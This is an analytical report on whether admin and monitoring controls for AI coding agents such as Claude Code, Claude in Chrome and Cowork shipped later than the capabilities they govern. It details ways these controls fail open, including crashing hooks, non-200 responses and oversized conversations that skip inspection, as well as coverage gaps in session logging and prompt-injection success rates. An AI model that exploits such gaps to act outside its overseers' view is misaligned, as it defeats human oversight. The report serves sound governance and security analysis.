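# Do safety and governance controls ship after capabilities in AI developer tools?

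## What counts as a control, and how to measure whether it came late

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools to finish a software task. The main ones on sale include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. People use an agent through a client, such as a terminal program, code editor, desktop app or website, and one agent often has several clients. Companies whose staff use these products want to decide what the agents can access, block some actions and keep a record of the rest. Vendors provide controls for all of this, but they also add new abilities every few days, and the controls often ship on different dates. Whether controls reliably come after abilities depends a good deal on which dates one compares.

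### What an agent does in one task

In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A language model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The model itself can only produce text, so it acts on the machine only through tools, which are pieces of software that open files, run commands or fetch web pages for it. To reach other systems, such as a company's database or ticket system, agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Each "MCP server" provides one set of these tools and data.

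Claude Code can run any command that its user could type into the terminal, including destructive ones, so it asks the user for permission before some steps. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test` and offers four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to "auto mode", and no. In auto mode, an automated classifier replaces most of these prompts. It reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode by default.

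An admin control is a setting by which an organisation allows, limits or forbids a feature for its members, who cannot override it. The permission prompt does not count, because the individual user answers it and can approve a bad command as easily as a good one. Anthropic's browser extension has both user and admin controls. A user can give Claude standing approval for a website, but according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, an organisation's blocklist keeps Claude off a site even if the user has approved it. The setting that lets an administrator forbid auto mode is also an admin control, but the auto-mode classifier is not, because Anthropic builds and runs that safeguard.

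### Before, during and after the session

Admin controls act before the agent has done anything. Managed settings, for example, are configuration that an organisation delivers to its members' machines or accounts, and they take precedence over the members' own settings. In Claude Code, an organisation's owner writes this configuration in an online console, such as a list of commands the agent must never run, and each member's client fetches it at startup and then every hour.

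According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, if a machine has never fetched the settings and a fetch fails, the client normally warns the user and starts without them. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that the action goes through when the control breaks. A control that fails closed refuses the action instead. Administrators can choose this behaviour with a setting that makes the client exit when it cannot fetch fresh rules, but a network fault then stops everybody's work.

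A blocking hook is a customer's own program that runs at a fixed point during the agent's session and can refuse an action before it happens. Suppose the agent, halfway through repairing the tests, tries to delete an old build folder and its contents with `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* uses this command as an example. Claude Code pauses before running it and passes the text to the customer's script, which finds `rm -rf` and returns a refusal with a reason. Claude Code then drops the command and shows the model the reason, and the agent continues working.

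This control also fails open by default. If the script crashes, the deletion goes ahead unless the customer has configured the hook to block on failure. Anyone can write a hook for their own use and remove it later. A hook becomes an organisation's control only when an administrator delivers it through managed settings, because members cannot switch off hooks delivered that way.

An audit log records who did what and when during a session, so that others can review it afterwards. It must be kept where the person or agent it covers cannot alter it. Claude Code's session history doesn't meet this condition. It saves every message, tool use and result, which is useful for resuming work, but it is a plain text file in the user's home folder that the user can edit or delete.

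Telemetry, the operational data a client sends out about its own activity, comes closer. It is useful for monitoring but isn't designed as a formal record. Administrators can turn it on for everyone and set where it is sent, though Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* warns that a developer can still disable one type of data unless the administrator locks that setting too. The formal log is also limited. The export that Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes goes back 180 days and identifies chats by number, without their titles or contents. An investigator could use it to confirm that a conversation took place but would need another source to learn what the agent did.

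### Three clocks

Lag is the number of days from a capability's release to the release of a control that governs it:

lag = date of the control − date of the capability

A positive number means the control came after the capability, zero means they came on the same day, and a negative number means the control came first. The capability's date is hard to pin down because a capability seldom has only one release date. Vendors tend to start with a trial release under limited promises, which they may call a "research preview", "experimental" or "beta". General availability, the release as a fully supported product, follows weeks or months later. Organisations may get access on either date or between the two.

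The delay can be measured from any of these dates. Measuring from first preview counts all the time in which anyone had the ability without the control. Measuring from general availability leaves out any time before the vendor declared the product finished. Measuring from first availability to organisations counts the days on which business customers, the people admin controls are meant for, had the ability without the control.

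Claude for Chrome shows how far apart the three can be. This browser extension, since renamed Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser with the user's existing logins. Claude Code can use it to test a web page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the early stages of the release. Anthropic released the extension to 1,000 subscribers of Max, a plan for individuals, on 26 August 2025. It widened access to 10,000 on 16 September, to the rest of the waiting list on 29 September and to every Max subscriber on 24 November.

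On 18 December, Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans, including Team and Enterprise, its plans for organisations. The same day's entry announced a switch to turn the extension on or off for a whole organisation, a blocklist of forbidden sites, and an allowlist of the only sites Claude may use. The extension was still in beta. Anthropic announced its general availability in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, dated 26 August 2026 on Anthropic's *Blog*.

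| Clock starts at | Date | Lag of the controls of 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First preview | 26 August 2025 | 114 days |
| General availability | 26 August 2026 | −251 days |
| First availability to organisations | 18 December 2025 | 0 days |

So the same switch was almost four months late, more than eight months early or exactly on time.

Claude for Chrome had real weaknesses at the start of the 114 days in which Anthropic gave employers no control over it. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests in which attackers hid instructions in web pages and emails. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time with no safeguards and 11.2% of the time with the launch safeguards. Users could restrict Claude to certain sites and had to confirm high-risk actions. But the first users were individuals from a waiting list, and Anthropic asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical.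 An employer could also still have a way to keep the extension out during those 114 days. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* points out that most Enterprise customers already manage Chrome extensions centrally and can use those tools to limit who installs this one.

The zero also needs a qualification, because the third clock, unlike the first, leaves out employees who install the extension on a work laptop with a personal Max subscription. Even after 18 December, the organisation's switch presumably did not affect them, since their accounts did not belong to the organisation. Anthropic now documents a separate Chrome policy that lets a company restrict the extension to accounts from a named organisation.

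General availability is the weakest of the three starting points in this case. A vendor can leave the word "beta" on a product for months after business customers have begun using it, which shortens the measured lag even though no control has shipped sooner. The third starting point is best for judging whether organisations receive abilities they cannot govern. The first should be reported alongside it, because staff do not always wait for their employer's plan before using a new ability.

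Each lag is also specific to one capability and one control, so a single product can have several. Enterprise administrators can now grant the Chrome extension to some roles and not others. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), custom roles did not exist until 9 April 2026, so this finer control came at least 226 days after the first preview and at least 112 days after organisations got access. The role setting makes controls look later than the switch does, so someone could choose between them to support either conclusion.

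### Controls in preview, partial controls and missing ones

The date of a control can be as hard to determine as the date of a capability, because some controls are themselves in preview. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software collect records, covers the content of Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic labels that part a beta. The delay ends at the beta's release for a company willing to rely on beta software, but lasts until general availability for a bank whose rules forbid it. Both dates are worth recording where they exist.

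A coverage gap is a period in which a control exists but does not apply to some client, plan or hosting route. The Chrome policy had one in the "Code" tab of Claude's desktop app, which runs Claude Code and supplies it with Chrome tools. Anthropic (2026) announced in the Claude Code changelog on 9 November 2026 that those tools would follow the organisation's policy for the extension, 326 days after the controls first appeared. The gap may have been shorter, since the changelog entry does not give the date the tools were added to the tab.

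A new client can open the same kind of gap by storing its data somewhere else. Claude Science, another Anthropic app, keeps conversations on each member's computer, and Anthropic's *Admin controls* says that most of the company's data-handling controls do not apply to them there. A control can therefore have no lag on the first client and a long gap on the second, and averaging the two would hide both.

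Some controls have never shipped. Zero data retention is an arrangement under which a vendor does not keep a customer's prompts and the model's answers. On 1 November 2026 Anthropic still did not support it for the Chrome extension, so the delay can only be given as a minimum of 432 days from the first preview and 318 days from availability to organisations. There is no sign that Anthropic plans to offer it, so "late" may be the wrong word. Still, leaving such cases out of a tally would make vendors look faster than they are, because the slowest controls are the most likely to be missing when the count stops.

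### What the sources can and cannot show

The dates come mostly from vendors' changelogs. These are good evidence that a feature had been announced by a certain day, but they can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic's general release notes have no entry for the extension's general availability in August 2026, and their entry for its launch a year earlier leaves out the limit of 1,000 users.

Vendors can also switch features on from their own servers, without releasing a new version that a changelog would list. Claude Code fetches these switches, called feature flags, and on 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a way for customers to stop the fetching. Vendors can also edit past entries. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) lists the August launch under the name "Claude for Chrome", and the company later rewrote the entry with the new name. That edit is harmless, but it shows that an old entry may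 not be what readers saw at the time.

Documentation has a worse problem, because vendors overwrite it. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic told Enterprise administrators on its help page that the Chrome extension was off by default and that they should enable it when ready. By 1 November, the same page listed it as on by default unless the administrator had already disabled it. Neither the page nor the general release notes recorded the change, so it can only be dated to within those 67 days. It appears to have affected companies that had left the setting at its default. No lag calculation would detect this change, because the control existed throughout, with the same name and in the same menu.

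Documentation more often gives a range for a control's release date than the exact date. If a page describes a control on 1 November, the control existed by then and may have existed for a year. An older copy of the page without the control narrows the range, although the control may have shipped before the writers documented it.

Issue trackers, the public lists where users report faults and request features, can reveal coverage gaps that no vendor announced. If a user complains that a rule has no effect in a particular client, the date of the complaint shows that someone had noticed the gap by then. But people don't open an issue to say that an allowlist worked, so a tracker cannot show what share of controls fail or come late. A single report may also result from a mistake in the user's configuration, so it is stronger evidence once a maintainer has confirmed it or another user has reproduced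 it.

The remaining risk is selection bias, because late controls are more memorable than controls that ship with the capability. A search for late controls will find the Chrome browser agent that ran for 114 days without an administrator's switch. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic gave its Microsoft 365 connector the ability to send email and edit files, but members could not use the new tools until an administrator had consented to the permissions and enabled them for the organisation. The same search will miss this case. The Chrome example was picked because its dates are unusually complete, so it does not show how common either kind of case is.

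## Claude Code: permissions, hooks and managed settings in the changelog

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the version number and date of each Claude Code release since the spring of 2025. Individual users could restrict the agent before the product was finished. Several controls for organisations came months later, and Anthropic has since fixed many of them, which makes it harder to decide when each one really arrived.

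Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May, with version 1.0.0. Every version up to 0.2.61 is dated 2 April 2025, so a feature in one of them existed by that day but may be weeks older. The changelog doesn't give the day of the preview, so most lags from the preview start on 28 February, the latest possible day, and are minimums. Only the latest possible date is known for the managed settings file, so its lag starts on 1 February and is a maximum.

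| Control | Version and date | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking hooks | 1.0.38, 30 June 2025 | Preview | At least 122 days |
| Managed settings file | By 28 July 2025 | Preview | At most 177 days |
| MCP allowlist and denylist | 2.0.22, 17 October 2025 | MCP setup commands, by 2 April 2025 | At least 198 days |
| Command sandbox | 2.0.24, 20 October 2025 | Preview | At least 234 days |
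| Policy lock on the sandbox | 2.0.30, 30 October 2025 | Command sandbox | 10 days |
| Central delivery of settings | 2.0.68, 12 December 2025 | Preview | At least 287 days |
| Required version range | 2.1.163, 4 June 2026 | Preview | At least 461 days |
| Fail-closed option for Agent SDK hooks | 3 November 2026 | Blocking hooks | 491 days |

Counting from general availability instead of the preview shortens the minimum delays by 83 days, to 39 days for hooks and 204 for central delivery. The preview is probably the fairer starting point, because early versions already worked with API keys from Anthropic's pay-per-use accounts. Companies could therefore try the agent without waiting for a business plan.

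### Rules before general availability

By 2 April 2025, users had a command for managing Claude's tool permissions. On 17 April, Anthropic let teams save permission rules in a project file, `.claude/settings.json`, so that everyone on the project shared them. A release with the same date let Claude use network commands such as `curl`, which can fetch and send data over the internet. On 25 April, Anthropic added a start-up option for banning named tools, 13 days before Claude could search the web.

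None of these was an admin control. A developer could edit the project file, and the start-up option worked only if the person starting the agent typed it. So Claude Code could already block a command in April, but a company had no documented way to enforce that block on its staff.

### What users wanted from hooks

When Anthropic released hooks on 30 June, it thanked the people who had contributed to issue 712 on its public tracker. The launch drew a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and the site frontpage has a copy. A commenter who appears to have written the original request hoped that hooks would help with "enterprise compliance and oversight of agentic behavior". They argued that a model provider cannot be responsible for matching every customer's requirements and can only offer a point at which customers enforce their own.

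Others in the thread complained that Claude sometimes missed instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance that the model reads. One wanted to let Claude run a project's tests but stop it from generating database changes with a very similar command. Someone replied that permission rules could already do this. The first commenter agreed but said more complex logic needed a script, and another added that the rules only did simple text matching. Anyone whose policy fitted in a simple rule therefore waited less than the 122 days.

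Neither the changelog nor the thread shows when the request was filed. It can't be older than the product it was about, so it was open for less than five months.

### How a blocking hook works

To set up a hook, a customer names an event in the agent's work, usually adds a filter, and names a program to run. The main event for blocking is `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model has chosen a tool and its inputs but before the tool runs. A filter of `Bash` limits the hook to shell commands. When Claude tries to delete the old build folder, Claude Code starts the customer's script and passes it a structured record like this one:

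```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "transcript_path": "/Users/maria/.claude/projects/shop/abc123.jsonl",
  "cwd": "/Users/maria/shop",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /tmp/build" }
}
```

The script can inspect the whole command and the folder in which Claude is working (`cwd`). It can also open the transcript to see what happened earlier in the session. It answers through its exit code, the number that every program returns when it ends, and can add a decision in the same structured format. Anthropic documents these results for an ordinary script:

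| Script's result | What happens to the command |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | The usual permission rules decide |
| Exit code 0 with "deny" | Claude Code blocks it and tells the model why |
| Exit code 0 with "ask" | Claude Code asks the user |
| Exit code 0 with "allow" | It skips the permission prompt |
| Exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks it, even if the script also printed "allow" |
| Any other exit code, without a valid decision | The hook does not stop it |
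| No answer before the time limit | The hook does not stop it |

Hooks can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. Anthropic's December 2025 post *Claude Code power user customization* recommends using hooks to block dangerous commands and to approve `npm test` automatically. What a hook can prevent also depends on the event that triggers it. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has finished, so it can flag a deletion but not stop it.

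### When the script crashes or hangs

The last two rows of the table show how a hook fails open, which is a serious weakness for a company that uses hooks to enforce a policy. If the script returns exit code 1, the conventional code for an error, or if the path to the script is mistyped, the user sees an error notice but the command can still go ahead.

Hooks have behaved this way since at least late July 2025. Anthropic's documentation from that month listed a default time limit of 60 seconds and stated that execution continues after any exit code other than 0 or 2. Its sample script for checking commands returned 1 when it couldn't read its input, so it would have let the command through. The sample only enforced a preference for one search program over another, so a failure would have done little harm, but a customer could easily have copied the pattern into a security check.

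On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an `onFailure: "block"` option for hook callbacks in its Agent SDK, a library for building agents. A callback is a function in the developer's program that does the job of a hook script. With the option set, a callback that fails blocks the action. The option came 491 days after Anthropic released hooks, but the lag for callbacks alone is shorter if Anthropic introduced them after June 2025.

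Version 2.1.295 added the same option for ordinary scripts, covering those that crash, time out, fail to start or return unreadable output. Script hooks had been out for more than 339 days by then, since 2.1.295 came after version 2.1.163, which dates from 4 June 2026.

Customers had a workaround in the meantime. Exit code 2 already blocked commands in July 2025, so an administrator could write the hook to return 2 on any error and give the check its own, shorter time limit. This makes the 491 days less serious, but only for companies that had read the table of exit codes closely. Testing for the failure also took some thought, because work continued both when a hook broke and when it ran correctly and found nothing to block.

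### From a file on each machine to central delivery

A company can enforce hooks on its staff only through managed settings. The July 2025 documentation already listed "Enterprise managed policy settings" among the places to define a hook. That documentation included a hook event Anthropic added on 19 July but not one added on 28 July, so managed settings existed by 28 July. They may be much older, possibly predating general availability.

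This first form of managed settings is a file on each computer. According to Anthropic's *managed settings*, an administrator saves it in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, using the company's existing tool for distributing files. The administrator then runs a status command on one machine to confirm that Claude Code has loaded the file.

On 12 December 2025, version 2.0.68 added "support for enterprise managed settings", which customers had to ask their account team to enable. This must have been something other than the managed settings file, because that file already existed on 3 December, when an entry changed its preferred folder on Windows. It was most likely the central delivery of settings that organisations now control from Anthropic's online console. If so, central delivery came at least 137 days after the file.

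Whether those days matter depends on the company. Anthropic considers the file stronger than central delivery for companies that manage their staff's devices, because the operating system can protect it from the user. With central delivery, a session can open before the settings arrive and run briefly without the restrictions. A company with managed laptops therefore lost little by waiting for December, but a small firm without device management had to put the file on every machine by hand.

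The managed settings file on an employee's laptop doesn't apply to cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's computers. The changelog mentions Claude Code on the web by 20 October 2025. If the file didn't apply to cloud sessions then either, they had neither form of managed settings for at least 53 days.

If an organization uses both forms, an administrator who adds a single rule in the console can switch off most of the rules in the file, apart from a short list of exceptions. This is because Claude Code, by default, uses the first managed source that contains any policy setting, and it checks the central one first. Until 31 October 2026, members had to approve some centrally delivered settings, including hooks, before those settings took effect. Anthropic then removed the approval step for Team and Enterprise logins.

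### MCP servers and the command sandbox

The allowlist and denylist for MCP servers are one of the clearer examples of a control shipping after the capability it governs. By 2 April 2025, a developer could add servers with a command, import them from Claude's desktop app, or commit them to a project so that colleagues got them too. Anthropic added the lists for organisations on 17 October, at least 198 days later and eight days after it launched plugins, which can include MCP servers.

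Companies had a partial substitute by July. Hooks could match the tools of a particular MCP server, so a hook in the managed settings file could refuse calls to every server except the approved ones. But some MCP servers are programs that run on the developer's own machine, and the hook could block calls to their tools without stopping the programs from starting.

The lists also left some servers out. On 4 November 2026, 383 days after releasing the lists, Anthropic made denylist entries written as web addresses apply to servers that it provides and to some connectors in cloud sessions. To block the remaining connectors, an administrator has to enter their names instead.

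The command sandbox, released on 20 October 2025, has the operating system confine a shell command, for example to a set of permitted internet domains, however the command is written. Permission rules check a command's text, and hooks usually do the same. Shell commands are hard to check this way because the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl` matches the command as Claude writes it, and recommends the sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the text. Claude had been running shell commands for at least 234 days when the sandbox was released. The first release covered Linux and Mac but not Windows, on which Claude Code had run natively since 11 July.

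Anthropic also designed the sandbox to let commands run outside it if they can't work inside it. Ten days later, in version 2.0.30, Anthropic let organisations disable this option by policy. This is the shortest lag in the table, perhaps because the control was a small addition to a feature Anthropic had just built.

New capabilities can still bypass a restriction like this. A "mod" is a plugin whose code runs inside Claude Code itself, and Claude can write one during a session. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed these mods to turn on in auto mode without asking the user, even where an organisation has blocked exits from the sandbox. Deny rules and organisation policy still apply to the tools a mod calls.

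### Required versions

Claude Code 2.1.163, released on 4 June 2026, let administrators set the oldest and newest versions that their members could run. *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026), from the Japanese IT consultancy Classmethod, also lists a security fix in that release for organisation rules that Claude Code had sometimes failed to apply. The fix protects only people who have installed it, and companies could now require a version that includes it. But older clients presumably ignore a setting they don't recognise, so companies still needed another way to get everyone to 2.1.163 first.

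The upper limit is more relevant to late controls, because a company can keep its staff on a version it has reviewed until there is a control for whatever is new. It is the only control in the table that lets a customer postpone a capability this way, and it came more than a year after general availability. It doesn't stop features that Anthropic switches on from its own servers, and it delays security fixes along with new capabilities.

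### Repairs to controls that had already shipped

The June fix was one of many. In September 2025, Anthropic made two security fixes, six days apart, to the permission checks on shell commands. On 30 October it fixed a fault that stopped hooks from running when a user had turned off permission prompts. Hooks matter most in that mode because no person reviews the commands. In April 2026 it fixed a fault in which one unrecognised hook name made Claude Code ignore an entire settings file. Later that month it fixed several cases in which deny rules missed commands they should have blocked, and one in which commands ran outside the sandbox without a prompt.

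Some faults made permission rules too strict. In December 2025, Anthropic fixed rules that had been rejecting valid commands. Such faults waste time, but people notice them quickly, whereas a rule that fails to apply can go unnoticed for months because nothing appears to be wrong.

These entries rarely record when a fault began, so they show when a problem ended but not how long it lasted. A long list of fixes is also poor evidence of carelessness, because a vendor that looks for faults and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither.

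Anthropic has dropped at least one safeguard too. In July 2025, Claude Code copied the user's hooks when a session started and required a review before later edits took effect, to protect against malicious changes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code normally picks up such edits automatically. However, Claude's file tools now prompt the user before editing settings files, which covers part of the same risk.

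### First release or first reliable release

An administrator might reasonably object to counting hooks as delivered on 30 June 2025, because they didn't run in one mode until October and had no built-in way to fail closed until 2026. A control that silently fails can be worse than none, because a company that knows it has no control will take other precautions, such as keeping the agent away from production systems.

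But the first reliable release is almost impossible to date. If a control counts as reliable only when it needs no later repairs, then permission rules were still not reliable in June 2026, and the next fix would move the date again. Vendors that kept quiet about their faults would also appear to have shipped reliable controls earlier.

It is better to measure the lag to the first release in which the control works as documented in ordinary use, and to record each known failure as a separate gap with its repair date. By that measure, hooks arrived on 30 June 2025. Failing open was documented behaviour, so the option to fail closed counts as a new control with its own lag of 491 days. The fault in the mode without prompts counts as a coverage gap that ended on 30 October. If that fault was there from the start, hooks became usable for a company whose developers worked in that mode at least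 244 days after the preview, twice the minimum for everyone else.

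## Anthropic's session records: Claude Cowork and Claude Code before and after August 2026

Most of Claude Code's late controls were fully effective from the day they shipped, but a late record of an agent's actions is missing the months before it existed. The clearest case at Anthropic is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work built on Claude Code. At first, Cowork ran only on the user's computer, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the agent's code separate from the rest of the system). It could work with local files and MCP servers from there.

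Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview for Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and extended it to Pro, a cheaper plan for individuals, on 16 January. The Enterprise plan included Cowork by 12 February. Cowork became generally available on 9 April.

### Missing from every central record

Enterprise customers have three central sources of records for ordinary chats. The audit log lists events such as sign-ins and deleted conversations, a data export is a bulk download that includes the text of chats, and the Compliance API lets the customer's own software fetch events and content. Cowork activity appeared in none of them, according to a copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that the Wayback Machine archived on 27 March 2026. Conversation history stayed on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic told organisations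 that needed an audit trail, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

That copy dates from the preview, but the gap apparently remained after general availability. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security assessment that was online in May, quotes the same advice. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) is better evidence. On 21 May, it listed chats, uploaded files and projects as the conversation content that the Compliance API could supply.

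Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers that "closes a gap". The announcement is undated, but it was online on 11 August 2026. It also covers Cowork on the web and on phones, which Anthropic launched on 7 July, so coverage most likely began between those two dates. Anthropic's release notes don't list the beta, so an administrator who relied on them would have missed it.

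| Counted from | Starting date | Lag of the session records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, general availability | 22 May 2025 | 411 to 446 days |
| Cowork, first preview | 12 January 2026 | 176 to 211 days |
| Cowork, first availability to organisations | 16 January to 12 February 2026 | 145 to 207 days |
| Cowork, general availability | 9 April 2026 | 89 to 124 days |

How the lag is measured matters less here than it did for the Chrome extension, because every row shows the control arriving after the capability. Even by the shortest measure, Anthropic sold Cowork as a finished product for about three months before Enterprise customers could retrieve their Cowork sessions.

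The Compliance API took longer to cover Claude Code, although Anthropic introduced the API in the same post that announced Claude Code for its business plans, *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*. The API covered chats from the start but did not cover Claude Code sessions until the following summer.

### What the beta left out

The beta did not include Claude Code on the web or Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's pay-per-use service for developers. It also excluded sessions that customers ran through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, three cloud services that offer Claude. Team plans had neither the Compliance API nor audit logs, so a small firm could give all its staff Cowork and have no formal record of its use.

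In August, Anthropic still labelled the Cowork and Claude Code coverage a beta. By November it had dropped the label, and its *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* listed two newer betas, for the Microsoft 365 add-ins and Claude Science. The Claude Platform still supplied no prompts or answers. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring tools, reports that the Compliance API does not cover the Claude agent that works in a company's chat channels, and that the most authoritative record of that agent's activity is the log of each service it connects to.

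### What a session record contains

For each session, the Compliance API returns one transcript from Anthropic's servers. It contains the user's prompts, Claude's answers, the content of web and MCP tool calls, and text from skills (reusable instructions) and artifacts (documents and other items Claude produces). The API also returns a verified user ID and email address, the organisation's ID, timestamps, and identifiers for the session and each message.

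If an employee asked Cowork to summarise a customer list and post the summary to an outside service through MCP, an investigator could read the request, the summary and what Claude sent. It is less clear what an investigator could see from a Claude Code session. The Anthropic announcement names only web and MCP tools, and does not mention shell commands or edits to local files, which make up much of a coding agent's work. A company that needs records of those can run a test session and check whether they appear.

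Both products send telemetry as separate events instead of a transcript. The events use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for operational data, and go to a collector that the customer runs. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an event can record which tool Claude called, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and whether a person approved it. All events from one prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can put the steps back in order.

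| | Session record | Cowork telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Enterprise | Team and Enterprise |
| Form | One transcript per session | A stream of events |
| Prompts and answers | Included | Left out by default in current versions |
| Kept by | Anthropic, until the customer fetches a copy | The customer |
| Before July 2026 | Not available | Available |

A company can add the missing text to telemetry by deploying a policy through its device management software. The policy does not affect sessions started on the web or on a phone.

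### Did telemetry fill the gap?

Telemetry narrowed the gap for companies that had set it up. Anthropic's March page already offered telemetry on tool activity, so Syracuse University went too far when it concluded that it would have "no centralized visibility" into which files Cowork opened or what actions it took. *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading*, a codenote blog post of the time, treated telemetry as a workable substitute for companies that didn't want to pay for Enterprise. Claude Code could send tool calls, costs and, if the company opted in, the text of prompts. Cowork used the same event format during its preview.

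The early data may have been more detailed than today's. Anthropic notes that some older versions of its desktop app send prompts, answers and tool inputs unless the customer sets a policy against it. A firm that connected a collector in the spring could therefore have something close to a transcript, possibly without meaning to collect one.

Cowork was on by default, but no events leave the client until an administrator enters a collector's address. Companies that had overlooked Cowork were therefore the least likely to have telemetry for it. Events without the text can show that Claude used an email tool at 14:05 with the user's approval, but not what the email said, which is usually what an investigator wants to know.

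Matching telemetry to other records was also hard. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes an account identifier that links telemetry to Compliance API records. Until the API covered Cowork, the identifier could link a person's Cowork events only to records of their other activity, such as chats. Anthropic said that telemetry doesn't replace audit logging for compliance, and it kept that statement in November, after the session records became available.

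So 211 days is a fair upper estimate of the time without a formal record. It overstates the lack of visibility for a well-prepared company, but it is correct for a company whose rules require a formal record.

### Why a late log cannot recover the missing months

Suppose in September a company discovers a leak from the previous March and wants to know whether Cowork had opened the leaked file. The Compliance API won't help, because in March Cowork's history existed only on the employee's computer. The company can ask for the laptop, if the employee still works there and the history is still on it. If the company was collecting telemetry in March, it can search that data for the path of the file's folder. Otherwise it can't establish what happened, even with tools Anthropic releases later.

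Adding logging late doesn't always lose this much history. In Anthropic's list of integrations, the security company Forcepoint advertises that its connector fills in a customer's earlier Claude activity as soon as the customer installs it. This can work for ordinary chats because Anthropic already stores them on its servers. Cowork's local sessions had no central copy. The loss occurred because Anthropic both kept the history on the user's machine and released the product before there was another way to collect it.

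An off-switch loses much less than a log does by arriving late. Cowork had one during the preview, though it applied to the whole organisation until 9 April, when Anthropic added control by role for Enterprise. If the switch had arrived only in August, an owner could still have used it that day to turn Cowork off completely. Neither a late switch nor a late log would undo any harm Cowork had already done, but without the log the company may never learn that there was any.

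The switch also gives Anthropic its best defence, which is that it had warned customers plainly and any organisation that needed records could keep Cowork off until they were available. This holds for a bank whose compliance department reads the help pages. It is weaker for everyone else, because somebody had to notice that Cowork was on before they could turn it off.

Anthropic states that the Compliance API returns Cowork sessions from the most recent 30 days, but it says this in a passage about organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so the limit may not apply to other customers. If it does, any company that wants a longer history has to fetch copies regularly. Administrators also can't yet delete local sessions through the API.

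### Checking a request before the model sees it

On 5 August 2026 Anthropic released a beta of inference hooks, which let a customer refuse a request before Claude processes it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), the only built-in checks of this kind until then were Claude Code's hooks, which run on the user's machine. Cowork had no such check until 205 days after its preview and 118 days after its general availability. Inference hooks became generally available on 5 November, 92 days after the beta (Digital Matters, *Claude Enterprise Security Controls*, 2026).

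"Inference" is the running of the model, and the check takes place on Anthropic's servers just before it. A developer therefore can't remove it from a laptop, and one configuration covers Claude Code, Cowork, chat and the Chrome extension. The documentation, Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, gives this sequence:

1. The user submits a prompt, and the app sends it to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic sends the conversation so far to a server that the customer or its security supplier runs, with a signature that the server can verify.
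3. The server answers "allow" or "deny", by default within five seconds.
4. If the answer is "allow", the model runs. If it is "deny", Anthropic rejects the request, tells the user why and logs the refusal.
5. When the model's response contains tool calls, Anthropic asks the server again before any of them runs.
6. The tool's result goes back to Anthropic with the next request, and the sequence returns to step 2.

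Take the agent that wants to delete an old build folder while repairing tests. At step 5 the customer's server receives the tool's name and the text `rm -rf /tmp/build`. It can answer:

```json
{
  "action": "deny",
  "deny_reason": "Company policy forbids recursive deletion."
}
```

Claude Code then does not run the command. According to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, the refusal also stops every other tool call in the same response and ends the response with an error. A hook on the user's machine is more selective, since it can refuse one command and let the agent continue.

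Step 5, the check on tool calls, seems to be newer than the rest. The August announcement describes checks only on prompts and tool results, and the November documentation marks the check on tool calls as new. So in its first weeks, the system could probably keep customer data from reaching the model but could not stop a deletion.

### When the customer's server fails

An administrator chooses one of three modes, which Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* sets out:

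| Mode | Server answers "deny" | Server is down or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the request (default) | Anthropic blocks the request | The request goes through unchecked |
| Block the request | Anthropic blocks the request | Anthropic blocks the request |
| Shadow mode, for trials | The request goes through | The request goes through |

Inference hooks fail open by default, as Claude Code's hooks do, but a menu setting, available by November, can make them fail closed. Claude Code's hooks had no equivalent for more than a year.

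Some ways to fail are easy to overlook. For example, a programmer might have the server refuse a request with an error code such as 403, which means "forbidden". Anthropic counts any status other than 200 as a failure, so in the default mode the refused request goes through.

An oversized conversation can cause the same result. Anthropic sends whole conversations, which in practice can approach 10 megabytes, while nginx, a common web server program, accepts at most 1 megabyte by default. Anthropic warns that it also counts as a failure when the server rejects an oversized prompt. With both products at their default settings, a long enough conversation would escape inspection, and a company would most expect to find sensitive data in long conversations with large attachments.

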